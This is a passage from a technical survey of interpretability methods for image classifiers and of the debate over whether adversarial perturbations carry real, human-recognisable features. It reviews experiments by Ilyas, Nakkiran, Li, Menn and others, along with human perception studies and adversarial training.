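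The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the picture depends on the photograph. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the soft pullback becomes the gradient. If $\tau$ were very large, every ReLU gate would be half open and max pooling would divide the signal evenly, so the backward pass would give the same picture for every photograph. The team report similar pictures over a moderate range of temperatures. But in 2025 they found it harder to get good pictures from a newer set of ResNet50 weights, perhaps because the units' inputs were distributed differently.

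### PullbackAscent

A single soft pullback is a map. To produce visible changes in a photograph, PullbackAscent follows the soft pullback for several steps:

$$x^{(t+1)} = x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \frac{\tilde{\nu}_u(x^{(t)})}{\lVert \tilde{\nu}_u(x^{(t)}) \rVert}$$

Here $\tilde{\nu}_u$ is the soft pullback, which the method recomputes at each image. By default, the method takes five steps of length $\alpha = 20$, and the explanation is the final image minus the original. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, five steps in the same direction would change each colour value of a 224-by-224 photograph by about 33 of 255 brightness levels. That is far larger than a typical adversarial perturbation, and closer to activation maximisation that starts from a photograph.

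A good control for the method is to take the same number of steps of the same length along the exact gradient. Only the backward rule differs, so any extra structure in the pullback's pictures must come from that rule. In the published examples, the changes made by PullbackAscent show recognisable parts of the target class, such as a mosque or a mud turtle. The effect of softer gates isn't specific to one formula, since Linse and colleagues, cited in the 2025 version, got clearer pictures from activation maximisation when they let more of the signal through closed gates in the backward pass.

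The controls for step size show a trade-off between visibility and localisation. On ResNet50, increasing the number of steps from two to ten made the maps less stable, and less of their content fell on objects of the target class.

### What improved in the benchmarks

Satkiewicz and colleagues tested a ResNet50, a VGG11 and a Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their preferred measure is Infidelity. It fills square patches of a photograph with random values and checks how well the map $e$ predicts the change in the score:

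$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(e \cdot I - (s(x) - s(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

where $I$ is the alteration. Focus uses mosaics of several photographs and measures how much of a map's positive content falls on those of the target class. In the usual set-up, half of each mosaic shows the target class, so an uninformative map scores about 0.5. Max Sensitivity measures how much the map changes under small random changes to the image. The table compares ascent along the gradient with ascent along the soft pullback.

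| Network | Infidelity (lower is better) | Focus (higher is better) | Max Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.5 → 5.4 | 0.584 → 0.726 | 1.27 → 0.24 |
| VGG11 | 18.5 → 5.6 | 0.557 → 0.623 | 1.22 → 0.39 |
| PVT | 4.5 → 1.6 | 0.551 → 0.554 | 1.24 → 0.86 |

The team made the same comparison for the single-pass map and for two kinds of averaging, SmoothGrad and FusionGrad, which also adds noise to the weights. With three networks and five measures, there were 60 comparisons. Counting only differences whose 95% interval excluded zero, the pullback was better in 46 and worse in 7. The team did not adjust for the number of comparisons.

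Infidelity and Focus improved in all 24 comparisons. But the other two faithfulness measures, which correlate a map's values with the effect of altering the corresponding parts of the image, improved in 11 of 24 and got worse in 6. When both methods averaged over noisy copies of the image, these two measures improved in only 1 of 12 comparisons and got worse in 5. On these measures, soft gates therefore seem to do much the same as averaging, but faster.

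The gradient was also likely to score worse than soft pullbacks on infidelity, because it describes the effect of tiny changes, while the test fills whole patches with random values. Fine positive and negative speckle largely cancels within a patch, which gives a smoother map an advantage. The result shows that soft pullbacks better predict the effects of large changes, but the exact gradient is still the right description of small ones, including those an attacker uses.

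The method softens the gates and replaces the gradient with a pullback, and the transformer results show the effect of the pullback alone. The transformer's smooth gates kept their normal temperature, so its single-pass pullback differs from the gradient only in holding gates, normalisation and attention fixed. This reduced Infidelity from 8.9 to 6.3 and raised Focus from 0.557 to 0.617, but made the map slightly less stable. The much larger gains in the two convolutional networks came from softening alone, because their unsoftened pullback is the gradient. The evidence therefore mostly supports averaging over gates, with little support for distinguishing pullbacks from gradients.

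A version from February 2026 treated transformers differently. A single soft pullback often highlighted the background, so the team added that pullback to the photograph at double strength and computed a second pullback from the result. They supposed that the first step would align the attention patterns with the target. But a map that highlights background may be correct, as with Zeiler and Fergus's grass detector, so a change that removes background from the map needs a justification other than how the map looks.

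### Are the maps specific to a class?

The claim that people can read the pullbacks is based on the published pictures. Unlike in the experiments of Borowski and Zimmermann, no participants named the patterns or used them to predict the network's answers.

Satkiewicz and colleagues check whether maps differ between classes. Their Random Logit score correlates the map for a photograph's true class with the map for another class chosen at random, and lower is better. For ascent on ResNet50, the score rose from 0.002 with the gradient to 0.212 with the pullback. It also rose to 0.136 on VGG11 and 0.121 on PVT. They attribute this to features that classes share, which would make sense for two breeds of dog, but a class chosen at random from the other 999 is usually unrelated to the photograph.

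The single-pass maps look better on this score than they are. The soft pullback on ResNet50 has a mean of 0.062 and a standard deviation of 0.42. The published definition makes each score an absolute value between 0 and 1, but scores in that range with a mean of 0.062 could not have a standard deviation above 0.24. The figures must therefore be averages of signed correlations, in which +0.4 and −0.4 cancel. A typical pair of maps has a correlation of about +0.4 or −0.4, and a strongly negative correlation means that the two maps contain much the same pattern with light and dark reversed.

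On ResNet50, the spread also grew as the gates got softer, rising steadily from 0.26 at a ReLU temperature of 0.3 to 0.45 at a temperature of 1. On VGG11 it hardly changed. One explanation is that some features, such as fur, raise some classes' scores and lower others'. A less welcome explanation is that softening makes the backward pass behave more like a fixed chain of matrices, which tends to send every class's signal to the same line, as in Sixt and colleagues' convergence result. The correlations are far from complete convergence. Comparing related and unrelated pairs of classes would help distinguish the two explanations.

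A weight randomisation test would help too, but the paper reports none in its main text or appendices, although it criticises earlier methods for failing sanity checks. There is some reason to expect the soft pullback to pass. Guided backpropagation recovers the photograph because it drops negative signals, whereas the soft pullback keeps them. In Nie and colleagues' random network, the contributions from positive and negative output weights should therefore cancel, as they do for the gradient. It is an open question whether the same happens in a deep trained network when only its top layers are randomised.

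### A simpler model inside the network

The 2025 version made a stronger claim for its maps, which it called excitation pullbacks. In the sum over paths, the weights along a path are the same for every image, and only the gates vary. If each image's pattern of open paths settled early in training, later training would only adjust the weights in a sum over fixed features. The network would then approximate a kernel machine, which is a linear model applied to a fixed transformation of its input.

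Satkiewicz and colleagues conjecture that something close to this happens. The actual gates keep changing, but the conjecture is that, from early in training, a stable pattern underneath them gives nearly the same outputs on the training images as the actual gates, with a correlation of perhaps 0.9 or more. They also conjecture that softened gates approximate this pattern. If both conjectures hold, the soft pullback approximates the gradient of the simpler model, and they argue that it is more faithful to the network's decisions than the network's own gradient.

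Their support for the first conjecture is indirect. Other researchers have found that much smaller subnetworks can achieve most of a network's performance, and that these sometimes emerge early in training. For the second, the 2025 version offered mainly pictures, on the grounds that a more regular model should have more recognisable gradients. But many things make a picture recognisable, including smoothing. A more direct check would take the soft pullback's dot product with each image and correlate it with the logit across many images and stages of training.

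A reader commenting on *it turns out that dnns are remarkably interpretable*, a post that introduced the method, warned that saliency maps had misled researchers before. The author replied by appealing to the conjecture, so the faithfulness of the maps depends on a claim nobody has tested. The current version of the paper leaves the idea to future work.

Keeping only some of the paths can also make the path view easier to interpret. Lim and colleagues give the example of a small network whose output for the input $(1, 4)$ is 3, which indicates the positive class. Two paths are open, with weights $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. The gradient is their sum, $(-2, 0)$, so the second input appears irrelevant. The first path alone shows the second input as evidence for the positive class, which Lim and colleagues consider a more consistent explanation of the positive output. Their algorithm therefore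 selects units that favour the target class over other classes.

In this network, though, a small change to the second input leaves the output unchanged. The selected path shows one side of a cancellation, much as guided backpropagation could show the signal but omit the haze pixel in the haze example. Such a picture may be a better guide to the evidence for a class, but an attacker who followed it would waste half their effort changing an input that has no net effect.

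### Networks trained to have readable directions

Instead of changing the backward pass of an existing network, researchers can train a network whose linear map is readable from the start. An ordinary unit computes $w \cdot x = \lVert w \rVert \lVert x \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between weights and input. The units in *B-cos Networks* (2022) instead compute

$$\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert \, |\cos\theta|^B \, \text{sign}(\cos\theta)$$

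With $B = 1$ this is the ordinary sum. With $B = 2$, an input at 60 degrees to the weights produces a quarter of the largest possible response instead of half. A unit can respond strongly only if its weights nearly align with its input, so training to raise the correct class's score also pushes the weights to resemble the inputs. *COMIX* (2025), which uses such networks to explain images through prototypes, describes this alignment as a key objective of training rather than a by-product.

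The unit's output equals $|\cos\theta|^{B-1}\, w \cdot x$, which is again a weighted sum with weights that depend on the input. A stack of these layers is therefore equivalent to a single matrix $W(x)$ for each image, and the row for a class serves as the explanation for that class. This is a pullback in the same sense as before, because it ignores how the factor $|\cos\theta|^{B-1}$ changes with the image. In CIFAR-10 experiments, the alignment of these rows increased notably as $B$ went from 1 to 2.5.

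In the haze example, let the signal be 1 and the haze 2, so the image is $(3, 2)$. An ordinary unit with the cancelling weights $(1, -1)$, scaled to length one, outputs 0.71. A B-cos unit with the same weights and $B = 2$ outputs only 0.14, because the image is mostly haze and points in a very different direction from the weights. Without the haze, the ordinary unit still outputs 0.71, but the B-cos unit's output rises to 0.5. So a single B-cos unit with cancelling weights has a much weaker output when the distractor is present, and the distractor still affects it. Under this pressure, the network has to separate signal from haze in some other way, perhaps over several layers.

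B-cos networks therefore get readable directions partly by learning something different from what a standard network learns. They are good evidence that a vision network can classify images using directions people can read. They don't show that such directions are hidden in a standard network, because a standard network can rely on cancellation, which the alignment pressure in B-cos networks is meant to discourage.

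### Learned top-down weights

All these methods send a signal back through the weights that the network uses to classify, but feedback can also have its own weights. *Dendritic error backpropagation in deep cortical microcircuits* (Sacramento, Costa and colleagues, 2018) models how the cortex might learn without exact backpropagation. Each model neuron receives input from the area below on one part of its dendrites and feedback from the area above on another. Local inhibitory cells learn to cancel the feedback they can predict, and the remainder is the error signal for learning.

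In one version, the top-down weights were random and fixed. A network with two hidden layers still learned to classify MNIST digits with 1.96% error, compared with 1.53% for standard backpropagation. Feedback can therefore help a network learn even if its weights, displayed as an image, would look like random noise.

In another version, the top-down weights learned to predict the activity of the area below. This network had 784 input neurons, 1,000 hidden ones and 10 outputs, and its error was 2.48%. To draw a digit, Sacramento and colleagues set the output neurons to the pattern for that digit, switched off the inhibition and the bottom-up input, and ran the network from top to bottom:

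$$\hat{x} = \phi\big(V_1\, \phi(V_2\, u)\big)$$

where $V_2$ and $V_1$ are the top-down weights and $\phi$ is the neurons' response function. The results resembled handwritten digits. When the researchers instead started from the hidden activity that a noisy digit produced, the top-down prediction removed most of the noise, along with some fine detail.

The training goal explains why such weights can draw. If the feedback has to predict an image $x$ from its class $c$ alone, and the penalty is the squared error, the best prediction is the average image of the class:

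$$\hat{x}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid c\,]$$

A network's ten outputs carry little information about a digit beyond its class, so the feedback from those outputs is a prototype. The prototype looks like a digit because it is a prediction of what digits look like.

By the same reasoning, learned feedback estimates the pattern described by Haufe and by Kindermans and colleagues. This pattern is the slope of the best linear prediction of the pixels from the output, so it can be learned through training, without a separate covariance calculation.

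Learned feedback also shares the pattern's weakness: it includes pixels that the unit ignores. In the haze example with a third pixel that equals the signal, a unit that computes $x_1 - x_2$ and one that copies $x_3$ have identical outputs. Feedback trained on either output learns the same weights, so we cannot tell from the picture which pixels the unit uses. With hidden layers, the forward weights have more influence because they determine the activities that the feedback learns to translate into pixels.

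Once training is over, even that influence is fixed. The formula for $\hat{x}$ contains only top-down weights, so replacing every forward weight with a random number would reduce the network's classifications to chance but leave the drawn digit unchanged. Sacramento and colleagues describe the feedback as an approximate inverse of the forward model, and it has to be judged as a separate model of the images. It need not share the forward pass's adversarial weaknesses.

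However, generative feedback can be part of classification. CNN-F, a convolutional design from 2020, alternates between classifying an image and generating an expectation of it from the current label, so that the two come to agree. The top-down signal therefore contributes to the label, and researchers could measure how much the label depends on it by switching it off.

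## Whether perturbations carry information about the data

Learned feedback can draw a digit because it is trained to predict what digits look like. An adversarial perturbation only has to change the label, and even untrained networks are vulnerable, so a perturbation could consist of nothing but accidents of the weights. But Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that a typical perturbation adds patterns that correlate with the target class in ordinary photographs, and that people see only noise because they don't notice those patterns.

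### Features that a small change can reverse

As the first section explained, Ilyas and colleagues call a function $f$ of the image a useful feature if it correlates with the label $y$. A robust feature has to pass a harder test. Let $\Delta$ be the set of changes an attacker may make, such as all changes below a certain length. The attacker picks the most damaging change for each image, and the feature is robust if its value still agrees with the label on average:

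$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature is non-robust if this worst-case average is below zero. Ordinary training does not use $\Delta$. People choose $\Delta$, usually to include only changes they would overlook, so whether a feature is robust depends partly on human eyesight.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs data that contains both sorts of feature. Suppose each image has 10,000 weak inputs, each equal to 0.03 times the label (1 or −1) plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single strong input equals the label in 95% of images and has the opposite sign in the rest. The attacker may shift every input by 0.06. The table shows how well the sign of each feature predicts the label, and the average of $y \cdot f$ after rescaling the feature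 to a variance of one.

| Feature | Correct before the shift | Correct after it | Average of $y \cdot f$ before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak input | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Mean of all 10,000 weak inputs | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| The strong input | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |

Each input is only weakly informative, but averaging 10,000 of them reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so a mean of 0.03 is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The attack moves the mean to three standard deviations on the wrong side. It shifts each input by only 6% of the noise in that input, and nobody looking at the image would see the shift or the information the inputs carry.

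A picture of this feature needn't look like anything recognizable either. Suppose the inputs are images of 100 by 100 pixels, and the label raises some randomly chosen pixels and lowers the rest instead of raising them all. A classifier that weights each pixel by the matching sign gets exactly the same results as before. The difference between the two classes now looks like static when displayed as an image, but it is still the best set of weights and an accurate picture of what distinguishes the classes.

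Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier that labels at least 99% of ordinary images correctly in such data must rely on the weak inputs, and gets at most 19% right under attack. Many small shifts add up, as in the linear account, but the example also shows where the weights come from. Training gives weight to each weak input because that input predicts the label. A second network trained on similar data will do the same, so the attack transfers to it.

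### Training images without non-robust features

Nobody can list the features of real photographs in this way, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to decide which features to keep. They treated the activity of its last hidden layer as the features it uses. For each training image, they picked another at random and altered it by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity as the first. They gave the altered image the first image's label. Whatever remained of the randomly chosen image could not help predict that label.

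They then trained a new network in the ordinary way on the altered images and tested it on unmodified ones. As a control, they built a second set of images the same way, using an ordinary network. The results below are for CIFAR-10. An attack of length 0.5 changes a typical colour value by about two of the 255 brightness steps.

| Training | Accuracy without attack | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
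|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images built from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made an ordinarily trained network far more robust, and the control shows that the image-building procedure did not cause this. Other architectures gave the same results, so the images don't simply encode one network's weights.

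The gain is smaller under harsher tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and let each colour value change by up to 4 of 255 steps. A network trained on the robust images got only 12.37% right. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because changes of this size can add up to a length of 0.87. But when the team used methods that learn from images without labels, robustness was only 0.23% with one method and 2.73% with another. So the altered data makes a network harder to fool under the original conditions, but robustness doesn't depend on the data alone.

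### Training on labels that look wrong

In the second experiment, the generalisation test from the first section, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on perturbed images labelled with the target class. They computed the perturbations on an ordinary network and limited the length of each to 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so the images looked unchanged and nearly all the labels looked wrong.

In one version, they chose the target at random. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". They also used Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs of animals into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and turtles. The table gives the new network's accuracy on unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

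| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% and 11%. The next-class result is more surprising because the visible content of the training images was consistently misleading. A network that learned from the shapes of cats would call every cat in the test set a deer. The new network instead gave the correct class for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and the next class for only 16.2%.

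When the perturbations instead came from an adversarially trained network, the new network trained with next-class labels got just 5.8% of test images right and assigned 65.5% to the next class. It had learned the visible content, apparently because these perturbations contained little that predicted the label. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks trained on ordinary perturbations on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. Those networks scored 44% and 55%, so their success doesn't depend on quirks of the original test images.

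### The steps of the argument

The conclusion that perturbations contain real features rests on four premises, and they are not equally secure.

1. *The visible content doesn't teach the new network the correct classes.* With next-class labels it teaches the wrong ones. With random labels it should teach nothing, but a perturbation might add a faint trace of a visible feature, such as a little blue for "airplane". Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh, who found that such leakage accounts for a small amount of accuracy.
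2. *Only the perturbation connects an image with its target class.* This is true by construction for random targets. For next-class targets, the original class is connected with the label too, but in a way that lowers accuracy on the test set.
3. *The new network does well on unmodified photographs.* This is the measured result. Together with the first two premises, it implies that the perturbations contain patterns that predict the target class in natural images.
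4. *The same patterns make the original network vulnerable.* This needs more evidence. A perturbation could have one part that predicts the class and another that exploits an accident of the weights, and the accidental part might be enough to change the label.

Even if all four premises are true, a predictive perturbation need not depict anything in the target class. The earlier haze detector measures the signal $s$ perfectly despite the haze $d$, but an attack on it changes the haze pixel as much as the signal pixel. Suppose we give each image a random label, shift its pixels slightly along $(0.5, -0.5)$ or the opposite direction, depending on the label, and fit a new linear classifier by least squares. With the variances used before, 1 for the signal and 4 for the haze, the new weights are proportional to $(1, -1.125)$. The new classifier's output is therefore proportional to $s - 0.125d$,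 which has a correlation of 0.97 with the signal.

The classifier learned to measure the signal almost perfectly, even though half of each perturbation is in a pixel that contains no signal. So a good filter that is a poor picture of the class can pass this version of the generalisation test, as it can the version with a fixed direction. Filter and picture can also differ in Ilyas and colleagues' theoretical model. For two normally distributed classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, the best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which generally point in a different direction from $\mu$.

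### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, attacked the fourth premise. He looked for perturbations that fool one network without containing anything that other networks would recognise as the target class. To do this, he trained ten further networks $f_i$ on the same data from different random starting weights, and searched for a perturbed image that minimises

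$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $L$ is the training loss. The first term pushes the network $f$ towards the wrong class $t$. The second keeps the other ten at the correct class $y$. If a pattern such as a blue tint pushes all eleven networks towards "airplane", the second term works against it, and only changes specific to $f$ remain.

Nakkiran used ResNet18 networks and CIFAR-10. He measured how often the attack produced the target class in the original network and in a freshly trained one. He then repeated the next-class experiment with the perturbed images.

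| Attack | Success on the original network | Success on a new network | After training on the images: correct class | After training on the images: next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, limit per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, limit per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, limit on length | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, limit on length | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

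His perturbations fooled the original network almost as reliably as the standard ones, but a network trained on images containing them learned only to match the visible content to the misleading labels. A perturbation can therefore fool even a trained network without containing predictive patterns.

Nakkiran also constructed data that he thinks have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. Every image is nearly all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a simple linear classifier can tell black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it reached 99.9% training accuracy. A perturbation of just 0.01 then changed its answer for almost every test image, because fitting the wrong labels had required the network to be very sensitive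 to the pixel noise. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust, so overfitting caused the vulnerability, as Tanay and Griffin had proposed for classifiers in general.

He also objects to the definition, arguing that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart with the same value on all natural data, so we learn nothing about the data from the definition. For instance, the score for the tilted boundary in the earlier two-pixel example, $x_1 + 10x_2$, predicts the class perfectly, but a small change to the pixels can reverse it. It therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature even though the second pixel carries no information.

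Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition allows such combinations but reply that their experiment rules them out. They are right about this example. An attack on $x_1 + 10x_2$ mostly changes the second pixel, so a network trained on the relabelled images would learn to rely on that pixel. The pixel is always 0 in natural images, so the network would do no better than chance on them. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether a perturbation carries information than the definition.

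Ilyas et al. reply to Nakkiran that they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to features. They claim that useful non-robust features exist and cause at least part of the vulnerability, so fixing the bugs would not remove all of it. They also see his result as support for their account of transfer. They had trained five architectures on images perturbed toward the next class and labelled as that class, and the architectures that learned more from these images were also easier to fool with perturbations from the original network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they don't transfer to other networks and networks trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images.

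Their argument against leakage is weaker. They argue that if perturbations contained only a small trace of real features, the new network would mostly follow the visible content and predict the next class. Instead, theirs gave the correct class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2%. But when Nakkiran repeated the experiment with a standard attack and a limit per pixel, the new network followed the visible content more often, 40.4% against 23.7% for the correct class. The balance apparently depends on the attack. That 23.7% is still much higher than the 2.5% his own perturbations produced, so standard perturbations contain some predictive information in either case. These figures don't show how much of a typical perturbation is feature and how much is accident. Recent work still allows for both. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* separates them, and the superposition that Gorton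 and Lewis propose as the cause could make either exploitable.

### Features without labels

A pattern can be useful for predicting labels but for little else. Li and colleagues argue that a real feature should also help networks that learn in other ways, as the features people use presumably would. They compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond similarly to altered copies of one image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise.

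They trained networks with each method on two sets of images, a robust set built from a robust network and a non-robust set built from an ordinary network, as in Ilyas and colleagues' first experiment. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features, tested it on natural images, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached when trained on natural images. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was at least 0.791 for the robust set with every method, but as low as 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for the non-robust set was 0.645 with supervised training and 0.141 with the diffusion model.

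Perturbations also transferred poorly between training methods. They fooled supervised networks with different architectures but rarely fooled a network of the same architecture trained with contrastive learning. This is a problem for any account in which the data alone determine which non-robust features a network learns. All the networks had learned from the same data, so the training objective must matter too.

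Li and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that non-robust features are "paradigm-wise shortcuts" rather than real features. In the non-robust images, most of the visible content comes from a randomly chosen photograph and is unrelated to the label. Without labels, nothing in training favors the faint predictive patterns over this much stronger content, and training a network to fill in patches or remove noise favors the stronger content. The failure of these methods shows that labels are needed to pick out the patterns, but the patterns could still predict the class. They remain features if the criterion is prediction, and Li and colleagues have in effect proposed a stricter one.

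### Averaging perturbations from 270 networks

If each perturbation mixes features shared across networks with noise specific to one network, averaging over many networks should make the shared features clearer. For example, if the noise is independent across networks and ten times as strong as the shared pattern, averaging 270 perturbations divides the noise by about 16, which leaves the pattern 1.6 times as strong as the noise.

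In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) used 270 pretrained ImageNet networks and 200 photographs from 20 classes. For each photograph, they made ten slightly noisy copies, attacked every copy on every network, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. The attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success. Single perturbations looked like noise, but the averages showed recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a shark.

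The researchers divided the 200 averages into four groups and had twelve people label the images in each group, choosing from the 20 classes. Excluding the highest and lowest score in each group, people chose the original photograph's class 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% expected from guessing. VGG-16, which had not contributed to the averages, recognised 56% of them but only 5.5% of the perturbations from a single ResNet-50.

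The averages were also stronger attacks. The researchers kept only the sign of each value, set every change to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and tested four networks. Accuracy fell from 81.8% to 63.3% with perturbations from one network, and to 13.2% with the averages. They then applied only the part of each average on the object, where people see a shape, or only the part on the background. Across three kinds of attack, the object part reduced accuracy to between 32.2% and 37.0%, and the background part to between 60.6% and 69.0%, although the background was the larger area.

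The shapes belong to the original object, however, not to the wrong class. They appear as a negative of the photograph, light where the object is dark, and adding them lowers its contrast. Some of this is to be expected from an untargeted attack. In a ReLU network without constant terms, a logit equals the dot product of its gradient with the image, so for the loss gradient from the first section

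$$x \cdot \nabla_x J = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y$$

The sum is an average of the logits, so it cannot exceed the largest one. If the network's answer is correct, $z_y$ is the largest, and the attack's first step is at least slightly opposed to the photograph. This also holds for untrained networks if the attack targets the class they rank first, so averages over untrained networks would be a useful control. The stronger effect of the object region is better evidence of learning, because the formula doesn't determine where in the photograph the opposition should be.

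Menn and colleagues suggest that such shapes partly explain why networks can learn from images with the wrong labels. This explanation requires the perturbations to contain shapes from the target class, and the evidence for those is weaker. In targeted attacks, the averaged perturbations gave a Siamese cat orange fur and stripes when the target was "tiger", and gave a hen a larger, redder crest when the target was "cock". The team chose these closely related classes because perturbations between very different classes, such as a car and a snake, tend to cancel when averaged. The 80.7% figure comes only from untargeted attacks.

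The experiment shows that a perturbation can look like noise to people and still contain part of a recognisable pattern. If a single perturbation fails the naming test, that is therefore weak evidence that nothing in it is recognisable. But averaging over 270 networks keeps what they have in common, and may remove much of what any one of them responds to.

### Whether perturbations influence people

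If people and networks learn from similar images, people might be slightly sensitive to the same patterns without being able to name them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* by showing 38 people photographs for only about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that cut visual processing short. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

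The researchers computed the perturbations on ten networks together, after blurring the input roughly as the eye does, so that the attack could use only detail that people can see. Colour values changed by 32 of 255 steps, which is clearly visible. For the control images, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its overall statistics but breaks its alignment with the photograph. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an airplane perturbed towards "dog". This tests whether a perturbation steers people's choices or merely degrades the image.

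Elsayed and colleagues report that the perturbations influenced people's choices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for an experiment with the same design, perturbation size and number of participants, and the data may be the same. In that experiment, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the upside-down control, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations.

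They also object that this design forces a person who sees a less convincing dog to answer "cat", even if the image looks nothing like a cat, and that large perturbations can cover up important parts of the object. When their participants could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, the error rate was still 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control, so covering may explain some of the effect.

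Three further experiments used longer viewing times and smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. They tended to choose the version that the networks also scored higher for that class.

| The two versions of the photograph | Participants | Bias (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
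| Perturbed towards its own class, and away from it | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Perturbed towards another class, and with the mirror image of that perturbation | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Perturbed towards the class in question, and towards a third class | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The last comparison is the most informative because both versions contain a perturbation towards some wrong class, so general damage to the picture can't explain why people prefer the one that matches the question. The bias appeared for all four sets of classes in each experiment and grew with the size of the perturbation, but it is small. If people agree with the networks on about 55% of trials, they might be slightly influenced every time, or they might notice something on a tenth of the trials and guess on the rest.

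Other studies used images with more obvious content. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to predict which label a machine would give to an image. People's predictions reliably agreed with the machines' labels across static-like images, collages of features, digits, photographs and 3D objects. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) found that this agreement was weak and varied greatly between participants and images. The researchers attributed much of it to educated guesses. For example, someone who sees only that an image is mostly red can correctly choose "fire engine" over "cabbage". When the researchers controlled which images and answer options people saw, agreement fell almost to chance.

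Veerabadran and colleagues accept that people could guess how others would answer in studies where the changes to the images were easy to see. This applies less to their own faint perturbations, but their participants chose between two images, and people can prefer one image without being able to say what differs. The results are therefore evidence that human vision is sensitive to the patterns, but not that people recognise them.

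Weak human sensitivity is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss non-robust features because their vision is not sharp enough or because they cannot take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. The 10,000 weak inputs form a spread-out pattern of this sort, and a viewer who combined even a few hundred of them would do slightly better than chance.

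The human experiments also favour patterns that networks share, because the researchers computed the perturbations on several networks at once. Nakkiran's perturbations would be a stricter control than flipped or mirrored ones, since they stay aligned with the photograph and fool one network but hardly any other. If people respond to predictive patterns that networks share, these perturbations should not shift their choices towards the target class.

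## Why robust networks have recognisable gradients

People see almost nothing in the perturbations that fool ordinary networks, so Veerabadran and colleagues needed hundreds of participants to detect an influence of a few percentage points. In networks trained to resist attack, however, the input gradients tend to follow the outlines of objects, even without smoothing or changes to the backward pass. Such a gradient is called perceptually aligned if changing an image along it adds patterns that people recognise as belonging to the target class.

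### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training minimises the average loss $L$ on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker can cause:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x + \delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

The inner part searches the allowed set $\Delta$ for the most damaging perturbation $\delta$ to each image. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network classifies the perturbed image correctly. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so most methods approximate it with projected gradient descent. This method takes several small steps that raise the loss, and whenever a step leaves $\Delta$, it moves the image back to the nearest allowed one. Every weight update needs new perturbations, which makes training much slower.

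Goodfellow and colleagues used a simpler version in 2014, with a single gradient-sign step and equal weight on clean and perturbed digits. It reduced a maxout network's error on perturbed digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. They also noticed that the network's weights became "significantly more localized and interpretable".

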